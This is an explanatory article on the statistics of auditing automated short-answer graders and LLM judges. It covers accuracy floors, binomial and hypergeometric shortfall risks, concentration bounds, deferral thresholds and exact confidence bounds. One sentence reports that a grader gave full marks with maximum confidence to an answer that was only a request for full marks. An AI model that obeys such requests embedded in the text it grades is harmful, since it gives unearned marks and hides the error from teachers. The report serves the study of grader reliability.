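# The risk that an automated grader falls below its accuracy floor, and how stricter targets reduce it

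## Accuracy floors, small audits and the chance of falling below the floor

An automated grader is software that marks answers a person would otherwise mark. Schools use such graders on short written answers. AI researchers use them on the output of other AI systems, and call a language model that does this scoring an "LLM judge". Users of these graders often set a minimum accuracy, measured against human marks, and let the grader work alone while it stays above that minimum. But people can re-mark only a small share of the answers, and in a small sample, luck can make a good grader fail its check or a poor one pass. Probability theory gives the chance of either error.

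A school might let an automated grader mark short answers alone if it is at least 90% accurate. To check, a teacher marks 50 of the same answers, picked at random, and counts how often the grader agrees. If the count is at least 45, the grader carries on; otherwise, the teachers go back to marking everything by hand.

The 90% is the *accuracy floor*, and the 50 answers are the *audit sample*. The *measured accuracy* is the share of those 50 on which grader and teacher agree. The *true accuracy*, written p, is the share the grader would get right across all the answers it marks, which is never observed directly. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) makes the same distinction between the errors counted in a test and the true error rate, which depends on an unknown distribution of cases. A cautious school also sets an *internal target* stricter than the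 floor, say 95%, and the gap between the two (here five percentage points) is its *margin*. The *shortfall risk* is the probability that accuracy is below the floor, and any statement of it needs to specify whether it refers to measured or true accuracy.

To meet an accuracy target, the school has to make the grader more accurate on the answers it marks alone, usually through *deferral*, in which the grader passes answers it is unsure about to a human marker. The fraction it keeps is the *automated share*. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (Schneider, Richner and Riser, 2022) describes such a system, built on about 10 million answers from the online assessment tool Classtime. The grader computes how similar a student's answer is to the teacher's model answer. It marks the answer correct above an upper threshold and incorrect below a lower one, and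 passes anything in between to the teacher. When the grader marked everything, it was right about 86.5% of the time. With a required accuracy of 90% on answers marked correct and 95% on answers marked incorrect, it kept 62% of the answers and was right on 92% of them. When the researchers required 98% and allowed no unjust fails, the automated share dropped to slightly above 10%.

### Four questions about one audit

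People ask at least four different things about an audit of 50 answers, often in the same words.

- If the true accuracy is, say, 0.93, how likely is the measured accuracy to come out below the floor?
- If the measured accuracy is 0.93, what could the true accuracy be?
- Given the audits so far, how likely is the next one to fall short?
- How accurate are the marks in this particular batch that nobody checked?

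Most of the calculations below answer the question that starts from a known true accuracy. This question is slightly artificial, since nobody knows the true accuracy. But it is the only one of the four with a one-line answer, and the answers to the other three include the same calculation.

Most mistakes happen when reasoning from a measured accuracy back to the true one. A grader whose true accuracy is 0.85, well under the floor, still gets 45 or more answers right in 22% of audits, so a pass does not establish that the grader meets the floor. Passing such a grader is a *false acceptance*. Failing a grader whose true accuracy does meet the floor is a *false rejection*. The school can use its audit to calculate an exact confidence bound, a lower limit on true accuracy that is wrong in at most a chosen share of repeated audits. The machine-learning textbook *The science of selection under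 uncertainty* (2025) warns that the probability in such a statement applies to the sample, which varies from draw to draw, and not to the true value, which is fixed.

A prediction for the next audit has to allow for chance in both the last audit's result and the next one's. Suppose the last audit came out at 47 out of 50, or 94%. If the true accuracy were exactly 94%, the next audit would fall below the floor 7.8% of the time. But the true accuracy might be 91%, which would make the risk 29%, or 97%, which would make it 0.4%. If those two were equally likely, the risk would average about 15%, nearly twice the figure for 94%.

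### The binomial tail

Suppose, then, that the true accuracy p is known. Each audited answer is a coin flip that comes up "right" with probability p. One particular sequence of 50 marks with k right and 50 − k wrong has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k). There are C(50, k) sequences with k right, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. Multiplying the two gives the probability of exactly k right answers. The audit falls short when k is anything from 0 to 44, so the shortfall risk is the sum

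P(at most 44 right) = Σ C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k), for k = 0, 1, …, 44.

Statisticians call this sum a binomial tail. A spreadsheet computes it in one cell: BINOM.DIST(44, 50, 0.95, TRUE) returns 0.038.

| True accuracy | Margin over the 90% floor | Chance that measured accuracy is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | 38% |
| 0.93 | 3 points | 13.5% |
| 0.95 | 5 points | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 7 points | 0.4% |

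A grader whose accuracy is exactly at the floor meets the requirement but still fails more than a third of its audits. A grader that meets a target three points higher has about a third of that risk, and at seven points higher, a failed audit is very rare. This pattern holds beyond these four rows. *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (Zhu, Li and Hayashi, 2022) proves that for any sample size and any cut-off below a perfect score, the binomial tail, here the chance of failing the audit, strictly falls as the grader's accuracy p rises.

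The risk for a grader centred on the floor is 38%, rather than 50%, because the school's rule treats exactly 45 correct out of 50 as a pass, and 18.5% of audits land on that count. Schneider and colleagues report a risk of 50% for their own system when it has no margin, which is what a smooth symmetric curve would give.

All this assumes that the 50 answers are independent draws from the population. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and says that everything else depends on it. The school's audit could easily violate it. If ten of the audited answers belong to one question that the grader has misread, all ten can be graded wrongly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of reading-comprehension tests with several questions about one passage, where a model may do well on an easy passage and badly on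 a hard one. Clustering like this makes audit results vary more than the binomial formula predicts, so the true shortfall risk for a grader with a decent margin is higher than the risk given in the table.

### When the bell curve is good enough

Over many audits the measured accuracy averages out at p. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of audited answers. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, gives the same formula for test error rates. With 50 answers the standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points at a true accuracy of 0.90, 3.1 points at 0.95 and 2.4 points at 0.97. Higher accuracy therefore helps twice over, because the grader moves away from the floor and its results also scatter less. At 0.93 the floor lies 0.8 standard deviations below the average. At 0.97 it lies 2.9 below.

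The traditional shortcut is to replace the binomial distribution with a normal distribution (the bell curve) that has the same mean and standard deviation, and to look up the tail probability in a table. Because counts are whole numbers, the cutoff is usually set at 44.5, halfway between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one. For the four rows above, this gives 41%, 13.4%, 2.6% and 0.05%. The 13.4% is very close to the exact binomial value, and the 41% is close enough. The 2.6% is too low by about a third, and the 0.05% is too low by a factor of eight.

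The approximation goes wrong because it uses a symmetric bell curve for audit results that are skewed. A grader with a true accuracy of 0.97 averages 48.5 right out of 50 and cannot score more than 50, so its results spread further below the average than above it, and the failed audits are in that lower tail. The approximation is worst for the accurate graders that a strict target is meant to produce, and it understates their chance of failing an audit.

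*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) examines the rules that 11 popular textbooks give for when the normal approximation is safe. A typical rule requires at least 5 expected successes and 5 expected failures, though some books require 10. The school's audit has 5 expected errors at a true accuracy of 0.90, which just meets the minimum of 5, but only 2.5 at 0.95 and 1.5 at 0.97. Even meeting the rule is weak protection. The paper shows that with 100 trials, a nominal 95% confidence interval based on the approximation contains the true value 95.2% of the time when the true proportion is 0.106, but 91.1% of the time when it is 0.107. The reliability jumps because counts are whole numbers, so a tiny change in the true proportion can put it outside the interval that a particular count produces.

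Newer work on AI evaluation has found the same problem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They also point out that at a perfect score the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. A school that saw 50 out of 50 would conclude that its grader was 100% accurate, with no margin of error, even though a grader with a true accuracy of 0.97 gets a perfect score in 22% of such audits. Langford calls the normal-approximation method a relic of times when computation was expensive, and there seems to be little reason to use it for an audit of this size except as a rough mental check.

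### Bounds that are true and too loose

Another family of methods gives up on the exact probability and provides a guaranteed ceiling instead. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. For independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample average falls at least ε below the true average is at most

exp(−2nε²).

Apply it to a grader with a true accuracy of 0.95 and the event "at most 44 right out of 50". A score of 44 is a measured accuracy of 0.88, so ε is 0.07, and the ceiling comes out at 0.61. A sharper tool is the Chernoff bound, exp(−n × D), where D is the relative entropy between the measured accuracy q and the true accuracy p:

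D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With q = 0.88 and p = 0.95, D is 0.0377 and the ceiling is 0.15. The exact probability is 0.038, so both this ceiling and the looser one of 0.61 are correct. But a school that tolerates a 5% risk would accept this grader based on the exact probability and reject it based on either ceiling.

In Langford's proof of the Chernoff bound, the slack comes from Markov's inequality. The proof first turns the count X into e^(−λX) for some positive λ, so that an unusually low count becomes an unusually large value. It then applies Markov's inequality, which holds that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by that threshold. Because the answers are independent, the average splits into 50 identical factors, one per answer, and the proof then picks the λ that makes the result smallest. Markov's inequality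 is crude, which is why the bound is 0.15 when the exact probability is 0.038. Hoeffding's bound is looser still, because it replaces D with 2(p − q)², which is never larger than D and here is 0.0098, about a quarter of it.

That second loss occurs because Hoeffding's formula contains no p. It uses only the fact that every mark lies between 0 and 1, so it has to hold even for a grader that is right half the time, when results vary the most. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the variance of a single mark is less than a fifth of that worst case, but the formula does not include this reduction. Even for a perfect grader, which cannot fail an audit, Hoeffding's ceiling on the chance of 44 or fewer right out of 50 is 0.24, so no grader could satisfy a 5% tolerance on that basis with 50 answers. For the grader at 0.95, the school would need an audit of about 560 answers before Hoeffding's figure dropped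 below 5%, while the exact calculation already gives 3.8% at 50.

Zhu and colleagues note that the Chernoff bound can exceed the true tail probability by an arbitrarily large factor. They derive upper and lower bounds that always stay within a factor of 89/44 (about two) of each other. For the school's case, their formulas put the probability between 0.0376 and 0.0388, which is close enough for practical purposes, although calculating the exact sum is just as easy with a computer.

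Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for part marks, where an answer can score 0.5 and the binomial formula no longer applies. It also helps with planning. *The science of selection under uncertainty* presents it as a relation between sample size, precision and risk, in which any two determine the third, even when the true accuracy is unknown.

### What a bigger audit does

The chance of falling below the floor also depends on the size of the audit. The next table compares a grader with a five-point margin to one with no margin, with the floor still at 90%.

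| Answers audited | Errors allowed | Shortfall risk at true accuracy 0.95 | Shortfall risk at true accuracy 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 42% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.1% | 44% |

When a grader's true accuracy is a margin above the floor, the risk that its measured accuracy falls below the floor drops quickly as the audit grows. Going from 100 answers to 200 cuts that risk to about a tenth. If the grader's true accuracy is exactly at the floor of 0.90, a larger audit raises the risk slightly, towards one half, because the measured accuracy tends to be closer to 0.90 but is less likely to equal it exactly.

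The sizes in the table are all multiples of ten, and the risk can differ considerably at sizes in between. In an audit of 49 answers, 90% is 44.1, so the grader needs 45 right and can make at most four errors. At a true accuracy of 0.95, its shortfall risk is 9.7%. Adding one answer allows a fifth error and lowers the risk to 3.8%. At 59 answers the limit is still five errors, and the risk rises to 7.4%. A contract that lets one side choose the sample size after the fact therefore gives that side some room to game the result.

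The same arithmetic works in reverse, to decide how many items people must check. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI models to scan records of test runs for flaws in the tests, and checked those scanners against human reviewers. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate above 5% would take about 75 clean records if people read them and about 120 if the scanners do, on the cautious assumption that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. They say their intervals use a normal approximation, but the binomial formula gives much the same answer. At a flaw rate of 5%, a human reader finds a flaw in 4% of records, so the chance of finding none in 75 records is 0.96^75, or 4.7%. For the scanners, the chance of finding none in 120 records is 0.975^120, or 4.8%.

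An audit can also be too small to be useful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for small AI evaluations that does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items. The cut-off is a judgement call, loosely based on simulations. With 15 answers and a 90% floor, the school's grader could make only one error without falling below the floor.

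### The batch that nobody checked

True accuracy covers all the answers the grader might ever mark, but a student is more interested in this term's exam. Say the grader marked 200 answers and the teacher audited 50 of them at random. The other 150 marks are a fixed set, and the unchecked part of the exam is below the floor if fewer than 135 of them are right.

If the true accuracy is known, the binomial formula still applies, with 150 in place of 50. For a grader with an accuracy of 0.95, the chance that fewer than 135 of the unchecked marks are right is about 0.4%. This is much lower than the 3.8% for the audit because the share of correct marks varies less by chance across 150 answers than across 50. The grader can fail its audit and still have marked the rest of the exam well.

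Often, though, the school would rather reason about the batch itself, without any assumption about a wider population. Then the number of errors among the 200 is a fixed unknown, and the only chance involved is in which 50 answers the teacher happened to pick. If the batch contains M errors, the probability that exactly j of them turn up in the audit is

C(M, j) × C(200 − M, 50 − j) / C(200, 50),

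which counts the samples with j errors and divides by the number of all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. It differs from the binomial because the teacher never draws the same answer twice, and each error that turns up leaves one fewer to find. With 10 errors in the batch, an overall accuracy of 95%, the audit falls short 1.7% of the time, compared with 3.8% under the binomial formula.

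*The science of selection under uncertainty* explains how sampling without replacement differs from sampling with replacement. If the answers drawn so far are better than average, the remaining ones must be worse than average, so further draws tend to bring the sample average back toward the batch average. Hoeffding's bound still holds for sampling without replacement. Serfling (1974) tightened it by accounting for the fraction of the batch sampled, and Bardenet and Maillard (2013) derived further bounds of the same kind.

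When a batch has a fixed number of errors, the fewer an audit finds, the more remain among the unchecked marks. Suppose the 200 answers contain 20 errors, which puts the batch exactly on the 90% floor. In 41% of possible audits, the teacher finds four errors or fewer and records an accuracy of 92% or better. At least 16 errors then remain among the 150 unchecked marks, so their accuracy is below 90%. To put a limit on the errors in the remainder, the school has to rule out the values of M that would make its audit result too improbable. The same reasoning produces an exact confidence bound for the true accuracy. If the batch contains many thousands of answers, removing 50 for an audit barely changes it, so the hypergeometric and binomial figures for the audit are practically the same.

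## Compare the audit with expected accuracy and raise the target as a precaution

An audit of 50 random answers requires 50 extra human marks. But a school that uses deferral already has human marks for every answer the grader was unsure about, because the teacher marked them. The grader can mark those answers too, so the school can count how often it would have been right and compare the result with its record on past exams. If the grader does about as well as usual, the school keeps its other marks. If it does worse, the school tightens the target or marks everything by hand. In 2022, Schneider and colleagues worked out the details of this practical way to control the risk. They call the answers that the grader marks alone *easy* and the ones it defers *difficult*.

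The check's main advantage is that it needs no extra marking, which would take up some of the time the grader is meant to save. It is also reasonable to expect errors to rise in both groups of answers together. When Schneider and colleagues reviewed 300 question-answer pairs, they found that some of the problems came from the teachers. One model answer read "treue" instead of "true". Such an error can distort the marks of every student who answered the question, whether or not the grader was confident.

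A practical assessment also compares the grader with human markers. Schneider and colleagues cite human error rates of 0.5% to 6% on repetitive tasks, and note that teachers' standards drift over time and that schools do little to monitor this. Even a simple check on the grader may therefore be more than teachers' marking receives.

### Two thresholds and two floors

The grader in the 2022 study measures similarity with LaBSE, a multilingual language model that turns each answer into a list of numbers. It cannot reason about the content, and it tended to accept near misses in mathematics, such as "7/80" for "7/40". Newer graders use large language models, so the study's accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the validation procedure would work the same way with any grader that defers.

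The researchers held back 20,000 questions from the training data, half for choosing thresholds and half for testing. With a single threshold, at a similarity of about 0.76, the grader marked every answer and reached the 86.5% accuracy mentioned earlier. With two thresholds, set to meet accuracy floors of 90% for "correct" marks and 95% for "incorrect" marks, it deferred answers with similarities between 0.5 and 0.89. The "incorrect" floor is higher because wrongly failing a student may be worse than wrongly passing one.

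Under these floors, the grader marked 49% of all answers correct and 13% incorrect. Weighted by those shares, the two floors average 91%, so the grader's overall accuracy of 92% was only just above the minimum. By subtraction, it would have been right on about 78% of the answers it deferred.

Schneider and colleagues consider an accuracy of about 90% too low for high-stakes exams, though it might be enough for practice tests or for flagging a teacher's doubtful marks. For high-stakes exams, they assume that a teaching assistant who marks once gets 98% right, and they require the same accuracy from the grader. They also set the accuracy floor for "incorrect" marks at 100%, which in effect stops the grader from failing anyone. With these settings, the automated share fell to slightly above 10%.

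### The check on difficult answers

The procedure has four steps.

1. From past data, the school works out how accurate the grader normally is on difficult answers.
2. The teacher marks the difficult answers in the new exam, and the school calculates the grader's accuracy on them.
3. If the new figure is at least as high as the old one, the school accepts the grader's marks on the easy answers.
4. If the new figure is lower by some amount, the school raises the required accuracy on easy answers by the same amount, so that the grader defers more of them. Or it can stop using the grader for this exam.

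Suppose the school's exam has 200 answers and the grader keeps 62% of them, as in the study. That leaves 124 easy answers and 76 difficult ones. On past exams the grader would have been right on 75% of the difficult answers. This time the teacher's marks show that it was right on 54 of the 76, or 71%. The shortfall is four percentage points, so the school raises its target for the easy answers from 90% to 94%.

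However, 76 answers is a small sample. A grader that had not changed would score below 75% in 44% of exams, and its average shortfall in those exams would be about 4.5 points. The school would therefore often raise its target because of noise, which does not harm the marks but takes up the teacher's time. In the other 56% of exams, the target would stay at the floor, with no margin. Schneider and colleagues had an extreme version of this problem. At some threshold settings, their samples contained only about five difficult answers, so a single altered mark moved the accuracy by 20 points.

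To test the check, they repeatedly drew a random 5% of their test answers and treated each draw as the set that a teacher would grade. They asked how likely accuracy on the easy answers in the draw was to fall below the floor by m or more, and how often the school would still use the grader. (Unlike a margin, which is measured above the floor, m is measured below it.) With m set to zero, they report 50% for both.

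### Why no margin means an even chance

The 50% risk comes from how people choose the threshold. A looser threshold lets the grader keep more answers, including less certain ones, so accuracy falls as the automated share rises. People who want to automate as much as possible while meeting the floor will loosen the threshold until average accuracy equals the floor. Accuracy on a new exam varies around that average, so it falls below the floor about half the time.

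A bigger exam helps no more than a bigger audit did, because it narrows the scatter but leaves it centred on the floor.

Searching for a threshold also introduces a small bias. Several thresholds may look acceptable on past data, some of them by luck, and the search picks the loosest. The grader's true accuracy at that threshold is therefore likely to be slightly lower than its measured accuracy. The effect is probably small with 10,000 questions for choosing thresholds, but a single school would have far fewer.

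The other 50% is the share of exams in which the school uses the grader. It comes from the same symmetry among the difficult answers, since the grader does better than its average on them half the time and worse half the time. If luck on the difficult answers is independent of luck on the easy ones, the school gives up the grader in half of its exams without lowering the 50% risk in the rest.

Schneider and colleagues recommend that a teacher reduce this risk by setting a constraint stricter than the accuracy she wants, which centres the scatter above the floor. They observe that most deviations are only a few percentage points, which suggests a margin of about that size. In the 50-answer audit, a five-point margin cut the risk of a measured accuracy below the floor to a tenth.

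### A threshold from development data

Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, chose their threshold in much the same way, and their results show the same scatter. The exam's administrators first set a permitted error e. The researchers then used a development set (graded answers that the model did not train on) to find the confidence threshold that automates the most answers while keeping the error at or below e. Answers below the threshold go to a human grader.

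The framework measures error as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the final score and the correct one. The average covers all answers, both human-marked and automated, and the framework treats the human marks as perfect. A limit on this combined error is therefore looser than the same limit on the automated marks alone. If the grader marks a share s of the answers and the combined error is e, the error on its own marks is e/√s. For example, if e is 0.08 and the grader marks half the answers, the error on its own marks is about 0.11.

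The experiments covered two datasets. ASAP-SAS has 10 questions in English on subjects such as biology. The RIKEN dataset has 17 questions in Japanese from exams run by a private education company, and the researchers used 250 answers for training and 250 for testing. A development set of only 50 answers would have given unstable thresholds, so they pooled five of them. They tried limits of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. They also tried three measures of confidence:

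- the model's own probability for the score it predicts
- a "trust score", which compares the distance to the nearest training answer with the same score and the distance to the nearest one with a different score
- the variance from a statistical method called Gaussian process regression

In most settings, the error on the test answers was around the permitted limit, e, and the choice of confidence measure made no significant difference. Funayama and colleagues count this as success, and it is a success at controlling the average error. But an error that scatters evenly around a limit exceeds it half the time, so a school that treats e as a hard maximum would need to set its target below e.

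Some questions got a margin by accident. On questions where two human graders agreed less than average, the test error was below the limit. Funayama and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the human marks. When a human mark in the development data was wrong, a confident and correct prediction counted as an error. This made the automated grader look less accurate than it was, so the search settled on a stricter threshold. As a result, a smaller share of answers was marked automatically. At the strictest limit, the automated grader marked about twice as many answers on the questions with high human agreement as on the others.

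Thresholds like these are still in use. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes the one in Funayama and colleagues' work as a way to constrain scoring errors. It also describes a framework that picks the threshold without setting an accuracy floor, by maximising Youden's index, which balances sensitivity against specificity.

### What the figure "below 0.0001" refers to

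Schneider and colleagues also report a risk that is thousands of times smaller than 50%. It concerns a different event.

They simulate a broken grader by counting 20% of its correct marks as errors, among easy and difficult answers alike. Its accuracy on difficult answers is now well below normal, so it would pass the check only if it scored roughly 2.5 to 5 standard deviations above its new average by chance. Under a bell curve, the chance of scoring at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average is 0.006, and for 5 standard deviations it is 3 in 10 million. For the setting with floors of 98% and 100%, they put the risk of the broken grader passing below 0.0001.

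So the figure is the chance that the grader passes its check on the difficult answers while its accuracy on the easy answers is at least 20 points below the floor. With no margin, the chance that accuracy is below 98% by any amount is still about one half. (The paper prints the inequality for passing the check the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, since the rule just before it requires the opposite.) The smallest of these numbers also deserves some scepticism because, at 5 standard deviations, it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the bell curve holds far beyond any data the researchers could have observed.

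How well the check works depends on the kind of failure it has to catch. Suppose the school's grader is normally right on 95% of easy answers and 75% of difficult ones, and it passes the check if it is right on at least 57 of the 76 difficult answers. The binomial formula gives the following chances.

| What goes wrong | True accuracy, easy answers | True accuracy, difficult answers | Chance of passing the check |
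|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| 1 in 15 correct marks becomes wrong, both groups | 89% | 70% | 21% |
| 1 in 5 correct marks becomes wrong, both groups | 76% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 5 correct marks becomes wrong, easy answers only | 76% | 75% | 56% |

The third row shows the failure that Schneider and colleagues simulated, which the check catches nearly every time. In the second row, the decline is just large enough to put accuracy on the easy answers below the floor, and the grader still passes in about a fifth of exams. In the last row, accuracy on the easy answers is as low as in the simulation, but the grader passes as often as one that has not declined. The check relies on a link between the two groups of answers, and the simulation creates that link by damaging both groups equally.

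### Whether easy and difficult answers go wrong together

Schneider and colleagues hoped to find that link in their data. If a sample's accuracy on difficult answers was a few points below normal, its accuracy on easy answers should also have been below normal. They found only a weak correlation between the two.

The strength of the correlation determines what a pass is worth. For two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that one is below its average when the other is above is

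1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

With no margin, a grader that has passed its check can still be below the accuracy floor on the easy answers. The chance of this is 50% at a correlation of r = 0, 44% at r = 0.2, 33% at r = 0.5, and still 14% at r = 0.9. When the correlation is weak, passing the check is hardly any evidence about the easy answers.

In fairness to the practical view, the test was almost bound to show a weak correlation. Each sample was drawn at random from the same large pool, so the samples differed only by luck, and luck with one set of answers does not carry over to another. In a real exam, however, a badly worded question or an unfamiliar topic can affect both groups of answers. The weak correlation shows that the check cannot detect bad luck, but not whether it can detect a grader that is unsuited to a particular exam.

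Some evidence on this comes from Texas, which uses deferral. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), an automated engine scored 9.7 million responses to the state's reading and language arts tests that spring, and people also scored about 28% of them. Human markers scored the responses on which the engine had low confidence and, separately, a random sample of about 10% to monitor the engine. On the 16 short-answer questions, the engine's score exactly matched the human score on average for 87.1% of the random sample and 72.5% of the low-confidence responses.

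These two figures rise and fall together from question to question. In the agency's results, their correlation is 0.91 across the eight one-point questions and 0.80 across the eight two-point questions. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the random sample includes some low-confidence responses. If they are as common there as elsewhere, subtracting them lowers the correlation to about 0.75 for both kinds of question. That is still much stronger than any correlation in random draws from one pool, which supports the idea that a question that gives the engine trouble does so on responses in general.

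It is still a rough guide for a school with a margin of a few points. Two of the one-point questions had almost the same agreement on the random sample (93.5% and 93.6%) but differed on the low-confidence responses (82.3% and 75.0%). Texas also had tens of thousands of responses to each question, and with only 76 difficult answers, sampling noise would hide much of the relationship. Finally, the Texas data compares different questions in one year, while the school wants to know whether this year's exam is like last year's.

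Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *CHiL(L)Grader*. They ran a grader on successive batches of science answers from elementary school pupils and retrained it after each batch on the corrected marks for the answers it had deferred. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large errors most. Between the second and third batches, agreement fell from 0.764 to 0.410 on the answers the grader kept, but rose from 0.253 to 0.327 on those it deferred. A teacher who looked only at the deferred answers would have concluded that the grader was improving. The case is harder to interpret because the grader was retrained between batches and because kappa depends on the mix of grades in a batch.

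*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, shows how confident errors can arise. The researchers adapted a grader to a university data mining exam and calibrated its confidence on earlier editions of the course, but it was overconfident on the new exam. In another experiment, a version with too little adaptation gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for full marks. Answers graded that confidently never go to the teacher, so the check on difficult answers cannot find the mistake.

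### What a stricter target achieves

Raising the target has better support than comparing the audit with expected accuracy. In tests of CHiLLER on 180 answers, the grader kept 151 at a confidence threshold of 0.50 and matched the teacher's exact grade on 82.1% of them. At a threshold of 0.60, it kept 127 and matched on 86.6%. Of the 24 answers that moved to the teacher, 10 (42%) had a wrong grade, compared with about 13% of those the grader kept. The earlier system showed the same pattern when Raikote and colleagues raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 on a set of engineering answers. The share it graded automatically fell from 90.3% to 44.6%, and kappa on those answers rose from 0.672 to 0.840.

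A strict target also limits the damage from an unnoticed failure. Schneider and colleagues point out that with their strictest floors, the grader marks only about 10% of the answers, so even if every mark were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by only about 10 points. If the grader's accuracy fell by 20 points, the error rate of the whole exam would rise by two points. With the looser floors, where the grader marks 62% of the answers, it would rise by about 12.

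A stricter threshold improves accuracy only to the extent that the grader is less confident about the answers it gets wrong. It would not exclude the answer that contained a request for full marks, because the grader's confidence in that grade was at the maximum. A grader that is overconfident on a new exam will also keep more answers than it should at every threshold, so a 95% target based on last year's data may produce accuracy below 95% this year. The margin added to the target has to cover this shortfall as well as random variation.

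The check on difficult answers is too slow to show when the school needs a small extra margin. Schneider and colleagues concede that a small set of answers reliably reveals only large deviations, and that finding a minor bias requires combining results from many exams. At the school, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% on difficult answers reaches 2.5 standard deviations only after about 470 such answers, or a little over six exams. By then the grader would have marked more than 700 easy answers on its own.

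## Let the grader work alone only when a confidence bound clears the floor

The check on difficult answers lets the grader keep working alone until its results look worse than usual. A stricter rule is to have teachers keep checking all of its marks until an audit shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that its true accuracy is at least the floor.

By this standard, the school's rule of 45 right out of 50 is too lenient. A grader with a true accuracy of only 80% would still get 45 or more right in about 5% of audits, so a score of 45 rules out only accuracies below about 80% with 95% confidence. Ruling out accuracies below 90% requires no more than one error in 50, or a measured accuracy of at least 98%.

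*Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes the same view of AI evaluation. It treats certification as a hypothesis test that a model has to pass, and uses an LLM judge to reduce the number of human labels the test needs. People label a small sample to measure how often the judge is wrong in each direction, and the test allows for those errors.

### Inspecting telephone parts

The idea comes from factories. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out how a buyer could decide whether to accept a batch of parts without testing every one. They wanted to put "a definite barrier" in the way of defective material at the lowest inspection cost.

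*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the plans that the Bell telephone companies used. An inspector checks a random sample of n pieces from a batch. If at most c of them are defective, the batch passes. Otherwise, someone inspects every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones. The school's rule has the same form, with n = 50, c = 5 and full human marking in place of full inspection.

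The engineers named the two possible mistakes after the party each one hurts. The *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a batch whose defect rate is at the highest tolerable level. The *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting a batch of normal quality. For a grader, these are the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. The consumers are the students and anyone else who relies on the marks. The producer's side includes the company that sells the grader and the teachers who hoped to save time.

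In one example, a batch has 1,000 pieces, the tolerable defect rate is 3%, and the consumer's risk is 10%. The factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%.

| Pieces in the sample | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average number inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

All four plans give the consumer the same protection. The smallest sample leads to the most inspection, because more than a quarter of normal batches fail it and then need a full check. Dodge and Romig choose the plan with 170 pieces, which needs the least work overall. They add that it makes little difference who inspects the failed batches, since the consumer will probably bear the cost.

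### Turning the binomial tail around

The binomial formula gives the chance of each audit result when the true accuracy is known. A confidence bound works in the other direction. The school takes its audit result as given and tries out different true accuracies. For each one, it calculates the probability of a result at least as good as the one it got, and if that probability is below 5%, it rules that accuracy out. The probability rises with the true accuracy, so the school ends up ruling out everything below a certain value and nothing above it. That value is the lower bound, p_L. With k right answers out of n and a permitted error rate δ, it solves

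Σ C(n, j) × p_L^j × (1 − p_L)^(n − j) = δ, for j = k, k + 1, …, n.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) introduced limits of this kind in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Statisticians call them exact because they use the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The guarantee holds because the bound exceeds the true accuracy only if the audit goes so well that the school wrongly rules out the true accuracy, which has probability at most δ.

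With 49 right out of 50, the sum has just two terms:

50 × p_L^49 × (1 − p_L) + p_L^50 = 0.05.

The solution is 0.909, which is above the floor. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows how to get the same number from the beta distribution. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 49, 2) returns 0.909, where 49 is the number of right answers and 2 is the number of errors plus one.

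| Errors in 50 | Measured accuracy | Lower bound on true accuracy (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 98% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 96% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 94% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 90% | 80.1% |

To decide only whether a grader passes or fails, the school can skip the equation and calculate how often a grader exactly at the floor would do this well by luck. A grader with a true accuracy of 0.90 has a 3.4% chance of making at most one error in 50 and an 11.2% chance of making at most two. Only the first figure is under 5%, so a grader can make at most one error and pass.

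Many statisticians consider exact bounds too cautious because they leave gaps like the one between 3.4% and the permitted 5%. The school cannot use its whole allowance because counts are whole numbers. According to Thulin's formula, the extra caution makes a two-sided interval longer by roughly 1/n on average, or two percentage points with 50 answers. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that usually comes close to its stated confidence, and Arawjo recommends it for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items.

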